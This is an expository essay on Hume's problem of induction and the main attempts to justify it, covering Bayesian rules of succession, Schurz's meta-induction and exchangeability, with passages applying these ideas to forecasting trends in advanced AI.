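# The problem of induction, acting on incomplete data, and forecasting advanced AI

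## Hume's problem of induction

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or from observed cases to a general rule. For example, a person who expects the next loaf of bread to nourish because every earlier loaf did has made an induction. The problem of induction is to explain what, if anything, justifies such inferences. Its best-known statement comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume gave a fuller version in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that neither pure reasoning nor reasoning from experience can justify induction, because pure reasoning cannot establish what unobserved cases are like, and reasoning from experience already assumes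 that they resemble observed ones.

For a long time few people treated this as a problem in its own right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, hardly anyone connected it with Hume until a group of Cambridge philosophers did so in the early twentieth century. In 1926 one of them, C. D. Broad, called it the skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

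### Deduction, induction and extrapolation

In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, all human beings are mortal and Madonna is a human being, so Madonna is mortal. But the conclusion adds no information to the premises. An induction does add information, as when people conclude that the next loaf of bread will nourish them because past loaves did. Its premises can therefore be true and its conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this alone is not a fault, since premises can support a conclusion without proving it. The problem is to explain why the past loaves support the expectation that the next one will nourish, rather than the opposite expectation.

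In the simplest inductions, someone concludes that the next A will be B because every observed A has been B. Extrapolation is a more elaborate induction, in which someone fits a pattern to past data and extends it beyond their range. Suppose a child is 110 centimetres tall at age five and 140 at ten, a steady gain of six centimetres a year. Extending that line gives a sensible prediction for age eleven but an implausible height of 2.6 metres at age thirty.

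### The argument

Hume begins with cause and effect because he thinks no other relation takes people beyond what they perceive and remember. People who hear a voice in the dark conclude that somebody is there because they know that people produce voices. They can't learn what a cause produces just by inspecting it. Hume writes that Adam, newly created with perfect powers of reason, could not have told from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Someone who had never seen two billiard balls collide could just as easily imagine the first one stopping, rolling back or leaping to the side. People learn causes from experience, by finding, for example, that flame and heat have always come together.

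Experience, however, directly informs people only about the objects they examined, at the time they examined them. A new loaf of bread looks like earlier ones, but people can't see whatever makes bread nourishing, as they can see its colour and texture. Hume therefore distinguishes the statement that objects of a certain appearance have always had a certain effect from the statement that further objects of that appearance will have it too. He grants that people always infer the second from the first, and even that they may do so justly, but he asks what reasoning connects them. That reasoning would need something like the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

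Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning that might establish the uniformity principle. One is demonstrative reasoning, the kind found in mathematics, which proves things whose denial is a contradiction, such as that three times five is half of thirty. The uniformity principle can be denied without contradiction. Anyone can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, or of trees that flower in December and wither in June. These things may never happen, but they involve no contradiction, so no demonstration can rule them out.

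The other kind is reasoning from experience, which Hume also calls probable reasoning. The natural argument of this kind is that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far and people who relied on its uniformity did well. But this argument is circular, because it infers unobserved cases from observed ones and so persuades only someone who already accepts the uniformity principle.

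In the *Treatise*, Hume also considers the reply that bread nourished people in the past because it has a power to nourish, and that anything with this power will nourish again. He grants the power for the sake of argument. Past meals then show only that those loaves had the power when people ate them. A new loaf looks the same, but concluding that it has the same power requires another induction, which needs its own support, and so on without end. Modern chemistry faces the same difficulty, because chemists learned what starch does from past samples of starch.

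Hume also notes that people hesitate to draw a conclusion from one case but draw it confidently from a hundred, although the hundredth case may be exactly like the first. A geometer, by contrast, learns as much from one circle as from all the circles in the universe. Hume thinks that if reason drew the conclusion from experience, it ought to draw it after a single case.

### The premises that carry the weight

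Leah Henderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, breaks the argument into eight premises. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. All arguments are either demonstrative or probable.
2. The inference from past cases to the next one presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes a conclusion whose denial is a contradiction.
4. The denial of the uniformity principle is not a contradiction.
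5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes it.
6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose that same principle.
7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from premises to conclusion in any inference that presupposes it.
8. If no such chain exists, the inference is not justified.

Premises 3 and 4 rule out a demonstrative argument for uniformity, and premises 5 and 6 rule out a probable one. Premise 1 allows no other kind, so there is no argument for uniformity. Given premises 2 and 7, no chain of reasoning connects the loaves already eaten with the next one, and by premise 8 the inference is therefore unjustified.

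If "demonstrative" in premise 3 means "deductive", the premise is false, because a deduction from premises that merely happen to be true can have a conclusion that merely happens to be true. In Henderson's entry, the word covers all reasoning that makes no appeal to observation. That reading fits Hume's text better, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Being able to imagine that the next loaf is poisonous shows that nobody can prove it harmless, but leaves open whether someone could prove, without appeal to observation, that poison is very unlikely given the record.

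Some philosophers doubt premise 2 because they think inductions about bread need not rest on a single general principle about nature. Even without that premise, the same dilemma arises for bread directly. There is no contradiction in a loaf that fails to nourish, and an argument from past loaves is an induction of the kind in dispute. Whether this circularity is vicious is a harder question, and many replies to Hume begin with premise 5.

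The sceptical conclusion depends on premise 8. Without it, the argument shows only that a certain chain of reasoning doesn't exist, and someone could accept that and still think it reasonable to expect the bread to nourish. Hume gives this view some support. Millican (2012) emphasises in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* that the last section of the *Enquiry* rejects the demand that people prove their faculties reliable before using them, since they would have to use those same faculties in the proof. On this approach, a faculty has some authority by default, and the sceptic has to find a specific fault in it.

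### Custom

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that custom or habit, rather than reasoning, takes people from past loaves to the next one. After finding two things together many times, a person who meets one of them expects the other. Hume does not claim to explain why people have this tendency. But habit would explain why the number of cases matters, because repetition strengthens a habit even when every repetition is the same. It would also explain why so many kinds of creatures can learn from experience. A child who has touched a candle flame keeps away from candles, but is unlikely to have reached that conclusion through a subtle argument that philosophers have failed to find.

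Nobody chooses these expectations. Hume compares them to the love a person feels on receiving a kindness, which no reasoning can produce or prevent. He therefore sees no danger that his argument will disrupt ordinary life. He also suggests that because our survival depends on these expectations, they are safer left to instinct, which "may be infallible in its operations", than to reason, which is slow, missing in infancy and prone to mistakes at every age.

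That remark is weaker than it looks. In the final section of the *Enquiry*, which Millican quotes, Hume warns that this instinct, like others, may be "fallacious and deceitful". The evidence that custom keeps human expectations in line with nature consists of past successes, so it can reassure only those who already trust the past. They can conclude from it that the habit has served well in the conditions where people have relied on it, but not that it will serve well everywhere.

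### What Hume concluded

Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to assert premise 8. The traditional reading makes him a thorough sceptic who held that all beliefs about the unobserved "are tied for last place" in reasonableness, a phrase of Barry Stroud's that Millican repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records Bertrand Russell's claim that if Hume's problem has no solution, there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity. The sceptical reading fits poorly with the rest of Hume's work. He wrote history and political economy, condemned superstition and advised the wise to proportion their belief to the evidence. Antony Flew, who held the sceptical reading, had to accuse him of flagrant inconsistency.

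Don Garrett and David Owen remove the inconsistency by reading the argument as psychology. Garrett explained his version in a public exchange with Peter Millican, published as Garrett and Millican (2011), *Reason, Induction and Causation in Hume's Philosophy*. He takes "reason" in Hume to mean the faculty of making inferences and "determined" to mean "caused". On this reading, Hume's claim that reason does not determine people to make inductions means that no prior reasoning causes the crucial step. Whether anyone ought to believe the result is a separate question. Owen's version differs in its details, but he has a good argument for the general approach, which Hsueh Qu reproduces in *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction*. Hume presents custom, a psychological mechanism, as the solution to his doubts, and a psychological mechanism would not answer doubts about justification.

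Millican objects that Hume's argument would then have a large gap. People often believe things because of bad arguments, so an investigation into what causes belief in uniformity would have to consider them, but Hume looks only at whether a sound argument exists. His contemporary Richard Price offered an argument of the sort Hume would have needed to exclude, claiming it is self-evident that constant events must have a constant cause. Hume would have thought this a fallacy, but a fallacy can still produce a belief. Loeb (2006) answers the objection without returning to scepticism. On his account, Hume assumes from the start that inductions are justified, so a bad argument could not be their source, and he then locates their justification in custom. Qu reaches a similar view from a line in which Hume promises to replace argument with a principle "of equal weight and authority". A principle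 that merely caused beliefs, without any claim to produce good ones, would hardly have equal authority.

The objection about bad arguments is a serious problem for a purely psychological reading, and Hume's lifelong reliance on evidence is at least as serious a problem for a purely sceptical one. The intermediate positions are now close to each other. Garrett and Millican agree that Hume grants human faculties a default authority. Garrett accepts that the uniformity principle cannot derive its credibility from independent reasoning, and Millican accepts that Hume endorsed induction as the only respectable way to learn about the unobserved. Hume does not advise anyone to stop using induction on any of these readings.

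### Three questions

Whether induction as a whole is justified is easy to confuse with why people make inductions. Hume answered the second question with custom, and psychologists now study it by experiment. Russell separated the two questions in 1912, and Karl Popper did so again later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with an example. If habit were the only defence of induction, the only objection to a person with different habits would be that most people do not think that way.

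Refuting Hume's argument would not settle which inductions are good. The uniformity principle does not specify the respects in which unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume remarks that eggs look alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. A child who stops growing at seventeen does not violate the uniformity of nature either. The line through the early measurements was a poor choice of pattern, as experience with other children would have shown. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume gave rules for choosing better. One is that when two similar objects have different effects, the difference must come from something in which the objects differ. The number of cases is only part of what makes an induction strong. Hume allowed that a single experiment can reveal a cause if the experimenter has carefully removed irrelevant circumstances, because vast experience supports the principle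 that like causes have like effects.

How to act on an induction is a further question. Hume answered the charge that his conduct refuted his doubts by saying that he was quite satisfied as an agent and wanted to know the foundation of induction only as a philosopher. In the passages of the *Enquiry* that Millican discusses, Hume adds that people who really gave up induction would sit in a stupor until they died. This shows that people must act on some inductions, but not how they should act on any particular one. Suppose that 99 in 100 mushrooms of a certain appearance have turned out to be edible and the rest deadly. A walker who finds another has good reason to predict that it is edible and good reason to leave it where it is. The decision depends on the record behind the prediction, but also on how much harm a mistake would do and what else the walker could do.

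Choosing which pattern to extend and how to act on it is much harder when forecasting advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, than when predicting the sunrise. People have seen the sun rise throughout human memory, under conditions that barely change. The record of modern AI systems covers a few years and a modest number of models, and developers keep changing the designs, training data, computing hardware and spending. Hume wrote that experience becomes useless as a guide if there is any suspicion that the course of nature may change. That suspicion is a philosophical exercise when applied to the sun, but a practical worry for AI forecasters, who have to judge which past conditions will last and for how long. Doubting the sunrise doesn't change anyone's plans, but companies and governments that doubt an AI trend have to decide what to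 build, fund or forbid while the record is still short, and waiting for more data is also a decision with drawbacks.

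## Attempts to justify induction

Anyone who accepts all eight premises of Hume's argument must also accept that the inference from past loaves of bread to the next one is unjustified. Philosophers who reject this conclusion disagree about which premise is wrong. Some look for a reason to trust induction that doesn't depend on experience, which premises 3 and 4 seem to rule out. Others argue that not all inductions rest on the same assumption, or that some circular arguments have value. Still others reject premise 8 and hold that an induction can be reasonable without a chain of reasoning that supports its conclusion. Karl Popper accepted Hume's conclusion but argued that science can do without induction.

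### Inference to the best explanation

Premises 3 and 4 leave open whether pure reasoning could make it probable that the next loaf will nourish. Bayesian replies try to show this using the probability calculus, but they need starting probabilities that the calculus doesn't supply. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster rely instead on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. If a coin lands heads fifty times in a row, a biased coin is a better explanation than chance. Anyone who accepts that the coin is biased has reason to expect more heads.

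The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, begins with the claim that a lasting regularity needs an explanation. Saying that bread always nourishes only restates the regularity more broadly, so the explanation has to be a law of nature that makes bread nourish. The next claim is that the best of the possible laws covers unobserved cases as well as observed ones. Armstrong thought that this kind of inference needs no support from experience, because making it is part of being rational.

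The main difficulty is that a law limited to the times and places people have observed would explain the past loaves equally well but imply nothing about the next one. Foster answers that a temporary law is more mysterious than a permanent one, because we would also have to explain why it holds only in that period. Gerhard Schurz (2021), in *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, objects that this preference already assumes that nature is uniform. Someone who expected the laws of nature to change now and then would find a temporary law the better explanation. Foster's answer does count against arbitrary end dates, but he still has to show that less mysterious explanations are more likely to be true. The obvious evidence is that they have been so far, and relying on that evidence requires induction.

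### Facts about particular subjects

Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton reject the assumption behind premise 5 that all inductions rest on one general principle. Nature is uniform only in some respects, as Hume's example of the eggs shows. Sober argues that Hume made a logical mistake. Every induction needs some assumption about how unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother.

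In Norton's version, the material theory of induction, facts about the subject matter justify each induction, rather than a general rule. Schurz illustrates this with bismuth. If a few samples melt at 271 °C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of the same element share their physical properties. Europeans had seen far more swans, all of them white, but they had no comparable fact about the colours of birds, and the swans of Australia turned out to be black. The theory also explains why, as Hume noticed, a single careful experiment can reveal a cause.

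But chemists learned from samples that all samples of an element share their physical properties. That was another induction, which needed further facts, also learned by induction. Hume's circle has become a regress, and Sober thinks the sceptic's conclusion still follows. Norton replies that the regress ends harmlessly, so the problem of induction disappears. Okasha claims only that an endless regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. On Hume's picture, all inductive reasoning depends on one enormous assumption that nobody can test, whereas people can test an assumption about bismuth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, doubt that this settles the matter, but agree that in practice researchers defend their inferences by citing specific assumptions.

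Schurz rejects Norton's reply because every local assumption is itself a generalisation that needs support. He is right that the local view has no answer for someone who doubts every induction at once, but it does have one for someone who doubts a single induction while accepting others, which is the usual situation in science.

Critics also question the claim that inductions share no rules. Okasha himself thinks people should revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, which looks like a general rule of learning. He replies that this rule alone doesn't determine what anyone should believe, because the result also depends on their earlier beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same idea to machine learning, where the no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation. A general-purpose algorithm can still be a good choice if its user supplies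 suitable assumptions about the problem.

### Defending induction by induction

Max Black, Richard Braithwaite and David Papineau reject premise 6 and defend the argument that induction will probably go on working because it has mostly worked so far. They agree that an argument is worthless if its conclusion is one of its premises, but this argument's only premise is that past inductions have mostly succeeded. It is instead rule-circular, meaning that it uses the rule whose reliability it is supposed to establish.

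Deduction is in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts that p is true and that p implies q, but refuses to conclude q. Achilles persuades the tortoise to also accept that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true, but the tortoise still refuses to conclude q. No argument can justify a basic rule of deduction to someone who is unwilling to use it, yet few people consider this a reason to doubt deduction.

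Wesley Salmon objected that rule-circular arguments can support absurd rules. He imagined a counter-inductivist, who always expects the opposite of what has mostly happened. Counter-induction has mostly failed in the past, so the counter-inductivist expects it to succeed. Counter-induction therefore supports itself in the same way that induction does. The two can't both be reliable, so an argument of this form is not enough to show that a rule is reliable.

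One answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses, is that people may trust their basic ways of reasoning until they find a specific reason for doubt. Counter-induction's many false predictions are such a reason, but only for people who already treat past records as a guide to the future. Papineau concedes that the inductive defence can't persuade a sceptic or a counter-inductivist, and regards it as a consistency check for people who already trust induction.

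That check has some value because induction could have failed it. Suppose events alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and a forecaster always predicts whichever has been more common so far, choosing 1 in a tie. Schurz shows that this forecaster is always wrong and that someone who always predicts the opposite is always right. A forecaster who reasoned inductively from this record would conclude that their rule was unreliable.

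Externalists hold that a reliable rule can justify people's beliefs even if they cannot show that it is reliable. Schurz objects that this justifies induction only if the world is uniform. By the same reasoning, counter-induction would be justified in a world that regularly reversed its past patterns, and people would still need some way to tell which world they live in.

### Induction and the meaning of "reasonable"

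In 1952, P. F. Strawson argued that the demand for a justification of induction was confused. Being reasonable, he said, means believing things in proportion to the strength of the evidence, and the evidence for a generalisation is strong when there are many favourable cases from a wide variety of circumstances. Forming beliefs this way is inductive reasoning, so induction is reasonable by definition. We can sensibly ask whether a particular belief has enough evidence behind it, just as we can ask whether a particular act is legal, but asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether the law as a whole is legal.

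This reply rejects premise 8, since a belief can meet the ordinary standards of evidence without any further argument for those standards. Ludwig Wittgenstein had similarly asked what kind of information someone would accept if they said that information about the past could never convince them about the future.

BonJour objects that a justification should give people reason to think their conclusions are likely to be true, which definitions can't do. Millions of people trust clairvoyants or divine guidance, as Schurz notes, and calling their beliefs "reasonable" wouldn't make their predictions more accurate. Strawson answers by separating the rationality of induction from its success. He grants that whether induction will continue to succeed is a factual question, and says that people have good inductive evidence that it will. This doesn't solve Hume's problem, because Hume wanted to know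 what entitles anyone to rely on such evidence. Strawson is more helpful on the standards for judging evidence, pointing out that a thousand cases from similar circumstances can be weaker evidence than a few dozen from very different ones.

### Reichenbach's pragmatic argument

Hans Reichenbach thought that Hume had refuted every attempt to show that inductive conclusions are true or even probable. He instead offered a practical reason for using induction. A doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could, has a good reason to operate. Reichenbach claimed that people have a similar reason to use induction.

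He took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a frequency, such as the proportion of heads in a long series of coin tosses. The frequency has a limit p if, for any margin, however small, it eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. Reichenbach's rule is to assume that the limit is close to the frequency observed so far. After two heads and a tail, for example, a person following the rule estimates the limit at about 2/3. If the next toss is a tail, the frequency falls to 1/2 and the person changes the estimate to match. Reichenbach called such an estimate a posit, meaning a statement that people treat as true in the way that a gambler bets on a horse. He then compared the possible outcomes:

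| | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Induction eventually finds it | Induction fails |
| Use another method | The method may or may not find it | The method fails |

If the observed frequency has a limit, it must by definition eventually get close to that limit and stay close. If it has no limit, no method can find one. Induction therefore succeeds whenever any method does.

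The argument is sound for Reichenbach's chosen aim, but that aim is a poor substitute for predicting well. The aim has no deadline, so the observed frequency could still be far from the limit after a million cases. Many other rules also achieve it, such as guessing 1/2 for the first million cases, whatever happens, and copying the observed frequency from then on. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it is simpler to use, but a simpler rule doesn't necessarily predict better. The philosopher Franz Huber correctly replies that people may choose any of these rules because they all serve the same goal, but this shows that the goal is easy to meet.

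The right-hand column of the table also changes if the aim is to predict individual events. Schurz gives the example of a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The proportion of 1s never settles, but keeps falling to 1/3 and rising again to more than 2/3. Yet anyone who notices the doubling can predict every event. A clairvoyant, if there were one, could likewise predict events that have no stable frequency. Reichenbach answered that people would recognise a clairvoyant's ability by applying induction to the clairvoyant's record, but he never showed that people could use it to predict as well as the clairvoyant.

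He also compared induction to fishing in an unexplored sea, where a man can't be sure of catching anything but has no chance unless he casts his net. Marc Lange points out that this assumes casting the net has no downside. If a wrong prediction would do serious harm, it may be better not to make one.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz develops Reichenbach's remark about the clairvoyant. He distinguishes induction about events (object-induction) from induction about the success of prediction methods (meta-induction). Hilary Putnam had shown that no computable rule for predicting events can be the best in every situation. For any such rule, someone can construct a sequence in which each event is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule always fails on that sequence, while another rule with the sequence built into it always succeeds. Schurz claims only that meta-induction does almost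 as well as the best accessible method, meaning the best method whose past record and current prediction the forecaster can observe.

Schurz describes a game in which m methods and a meta-inductivist each predict the next event in every round. The methods can be statistical models, human experts or supposed clairvoyants. Each event is a number from 0 to 1. For example, if rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, a prediction of 0.8 is an 80% forecast of rain. A prediction scores 1 minus its distance from the event, and a method's success rate is its average score so far. Schurz assumes nothing about the events, so an adversary could even choose them to make the meta-inductivist fail.

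The simplest strategy for a meta-inductivist is to copy the method with the best record. This works if one method eventually takes the lead for good, but in other cases it can fail badly. Schurz simulated a game with four methods that predicted wrongly whenever the meta-inductivist copied them. Even though the meta-inductivist switched methods only when another one took a clear lead, its success rate fell to zero, while the four methods averaged about 3/4. Something similar can happen in a stock market bubble, where a recommendation attracts so many buyers that the stock's price rises too far and then crashes.

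A better strategy is to predict a weighted average of all the methods' predictions. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains the standard way of choosing the weights. Method i receives the weight

w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>ηR<sub>i</sub></sup>

where R<sub>i</sub> is the method's total score so far minus the meta-inductivist's. The number η determines how strongly the weights respond to past success. Schurz sets it to √(8 ln m / (n + 1)) after n rounds. Suppose that after 100 days one weather forecaster has a total score of 80 and another has 70. Then η is about 0.23, and the better forecaster gets about ten times the weight of the other. If they now forecast rain with probabilities of 80% and 30%, the meta-inductivist's forecast is about 76%.

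Schurz takes the central theorem from work on machine learning by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For any sequence of events and any finite set of m methods, after n rounds,

meta-inductivist's success rate ≥ best method's success rate − 1.78 √(ln m / n)

With ten methods, the meta-inductivist is at most 0.27 behind the best method after 100 rounds, 0.085 behind after 1,000 and 0.027 behind after 10,000. In the long run, this maximum gap shrinks to zero. It grows only slowly as methods are added. With 1,000 methods instead of ten, the maximum gap after 1,000 rounds is 0.15.

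The proof works because an average prediction is never further from the event than the methods' predictions are on average. An adversary who makes the average prediction fail must therefore also make the methods with most of the weight fail. This protection disappears if forecasters may only answer yes or no. Suppose one method always predicts rain and another always predicts a dry day. An adversary can make the meta-inductivist wrong every day, but one of the two methods will be right at least half the time.

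The guarantee is much stronger for some ways of measuring error. Suppose a forecaster's loss in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A meta-inductivist who starts with equal weights on m methods and updates them by Bayes's rule gives the whole sequence of events at least 1/m of the probability that the best method gave it. Sterkenburg takes logarithms to show that the meta-inductivist's total loss exceeds the best method's by at most ln m. With ten methods, that is about 2.3, however many rounds there are.

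These theorems compare the meta-inductivist only with the available methods, so if all of those predict badly, the meta-inductivist may too. The theorems also don't single out one strategy, since several ways of weighting the methods do equally well in the long run. Nor do the theorems favour object-induction in advance, since a meta-inductivist would follow clairvoyants if they had the best record.

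Schurz therefore adds the premise, drawn from experience, that object-induction has been much more successful so far than its accessible rivals, and concludes that people are justified in continuing to favour it. Unlike the older inductive defence, this argument isn't circular, because mathematics supports the rule that leads from the past record to the conclusion.

Sterkenburg accepts much of this but finds two gaps. The meta-inductivist must give object-induction almost all the weight to predict what it predicts, so object-induction's record has to be far better than its rivals', not merely the best. The argument also justifies following object-induction only for now, because the meta-inductivist would gradually switch to another method if that method began to do better. The second gap seems logically acceptable to me, since Hume's argument gives no reason to expect a permanent guarantee,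 but it matters for forecasts of the distant future.

Schurz's theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of methods. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical procedure that averages over all possible computer programs, removes that limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) builds on Schurz's idea that only accessible predictors matter. It proves that a predictor can beat a version of this procedure only to the extent that information about the data is already built into the predictor. But nobody can run the procedure exactly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) uses Putnam's construction to show that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another computable predictor gets right, so no computable predictor can match all the others.

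### Popper's rejection of induction

Popper agreed with Hume that no number of observations can justify a general theory, but he denied that scientists need such a justification. In his account, they guess at a theory, deduce predictions from it and try to prove it wrong. One black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, and the refutation is purely deductive. Popper also rejected Hume's psychology. He thought people are born expecting regularities and impose them on the world before they have seen any repetition.

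Nielson and Elton (2021) defend this view in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*. They point out that astronomers didn't need thousands of observations of Mercury's orbit to see that something was wrong with Newton's physics. They argue that when a test refutes Newton's theory but not Einstein's, scientists can reasonably prefer Einstein's without claiming that it is certain or even probable.

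Salmon objected that this isn't enough for making decisions. At any time, many theories that make different predictions have passed every test so far. For example, the theory that bread nourishes and the theory that bread nourishes only until tomorrow have passed the same tests. Popper said that scientists should prefer the better corroborated theory, meaning the one that has stood up better to severe tests. But if corroboration only describes past performance, it gives an engineer no reason to rely on the theory when building the next bridge. If it does give such a reason, the engineer is making an induction from past tests to future performance.

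Nielson and Elton answer that people can adopt the surviving theory because it is the only one left. This works when one theory survives, but Salmon's objection concerns cases where several do. Popper's account is more convincing as advice on finding and testing theories than as an explanation of why people should act on them.

### Extending a trend

None of these replies shows that a particular trend will continue, but each has consequences for someone who extends one. Suppose a forecaster draws a line through the test scores of successive AI models and extends it by several years. If the forecaster relies on inference to the best explanation, they need to explain why scores have risen. If growth in computing budgets is part of the explanation, the forecast depends on whether budgets keep growing. On Norton's view, the forecaster must also identify the facts that make earlier models a good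 guide to later ones, and find evidence for those facts.

Under the inductive defence, the relevant evidence is how well people have done when extending similar trends, including trends that later broke. By Strawson's standard, the variety of the evidence matters as well as the amount. Twenty models with similar designs support the forecast less well than twenty that differ in design, developer and training data. Reichenbach's argument supports revising the trend line as new scores arrive, but it can't show how accurate the current line is. Lange's objection also applies if acting on a wrong forecast would cause large losses.

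A follower of Schurz would keep scores for several forecasting methods and combine their predictions, but the theorem guarantees little when there are few results. With ten methods and seven past predictions, the maximum gap is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. After twenty predictions it is still 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who makes one prediction a year would need many decades to benefit from the guarantee. The forecaster can use Popper's approach immediately, by stating in advance which scores would refute the trend and then looking for the models and tests most likely to produce them.

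## From a record of cases to a probability

Someone who decides to rely on a record of cases still has to decide how confident to be about the next case. The standard method comes from Thomas Bayes, whose essay was published in the 1760s, after his death. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, reports that Richard Price, who prepared the essay for publication, thought it refuted Hume. The method turns a record into a probability, but only for someone who assigned probabilities before seeing the record.

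### Bayes' rule

Mathematicians of Hume's time could calculate what to expect from a known cause. If six of the ten balls in an urn are white, a random draw produces a white ball with probability 0.6. Induction runs in the other direction, from the draws to the contents of the urn. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the average of P(E | H) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

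Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill an urn with nine white balls and one black one, or with five of each. A second person, who did not see the toss, draws a white ball and puts it back. The posterior probability that the urn is mostly white is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.64. The probability that the next ball is white rises from 0.70 to about 0.76. After ten white balls in a row, the probability that the urn is mostly white is 0.997.

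This calculation is uncontroversial because the coin toss supplies the prior. The share of loaves that nourish people was not set by a coin toss, so anyone who applies the rule to bread has to get the prior from somewhere else.

### The rule of succession

Bayes and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown proportion θ of white balls, and treated every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally probable. If the proportion is θ, the probability of drawing n white balls in a row is θ<sup>n</sup>. The average of θ<sup>n</sup> over all values of θ is 1/(n + 1), so that is the probability of n white balls in a row for someone who does not know θ. The probability of n + 1 in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that the next ball is white after n white balls:

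P(next white | n white out of n) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

With s successes in n trials, a similar calculation gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This is the success rate we get if we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For example, after 90 white balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next ball is white is 91/102, or about 0.89.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and put the probability of another sunrise at 1,826,214/1,826,215. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, he immediately added that this number applies only to someone who knows nothing else about the sun. Anyone who understands why it rises, he said, should be far more confident.

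### The next case and the general law

After 100 successes in 100 trials, the rule gives the next trial a 101/102 chance of success, about 99%. The probability that the next 100 trials all succeed is 101/201, just over one half. Raising 101/102 to the 100th power would give 37%, but that ignores the evidence each further success would add. In general, after n successes in n trials, the probability that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 1,000 further successes after 100, this is about 9%. By the same formula, Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises give about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years.

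As m grows, the probability falls towards zero. A general law covers every future case, so under Laplace's assumption it has probability zero however long the record is. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) traces this to the prior. Laplace spread probability evenly over infinitely many proportions, so the single value θ = 1 got none. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

A law can never be more probable than the next case, because it implies the next case and much else. But a probability of exactly zero is hard to accept. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014 computers had confirmed it up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, yet someone who followed Laplace would have to be certain that it fails somewhere. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys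 said that Laplace's result did not match his own beliefs or anybody else's.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932. Its simplest form gives the law a prior probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over the possible proportions. After n successes, the law has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability that the next case is an exception falls to 1/(n + 2)<sup>2</sup>. After 100 successes, the chance of another 100 in a row is 99.5%, compared with Laplace's 50.2%. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

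### Exchangeability

The urn model also assumes that all the draws come from the same urn. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s how to state this assumption without mentioning an urn. A person regards a series of observations as exchangeable if they would assign it the same probability in any order. White, white, black must be as probable as black, white, white, and the same must hold for longer series.

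De Finetti proved that if an endless series of successes and failures is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution Q over the proportions θ such that

P(a particular series with s successes in n trials) = ∫ θ<sup>s</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>n−s</sup> dQ(θ)

Anyone who thinks the order of the cases is irrelevant must therefore reason as if someone had picked an urn at random, with Q as the prior over its contents, and was now drawing from it with replacement. Anyone who reasons this way must also treat the order as irrelevant. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang, 2026) presents the irrelevance of order as the mathematical form of Hume's uniformity principle, because it treats past and future cases symmetrically.

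They also explain why exchangeability has to be weaker than independence. If a gambler is sure that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent, 100 heads in a row leave the probability of another head at 1/2. If the gambler does not know the coin's bias, the tosses are exchangeable but not independent, because each head is evidence about the bias and so about the next toss.

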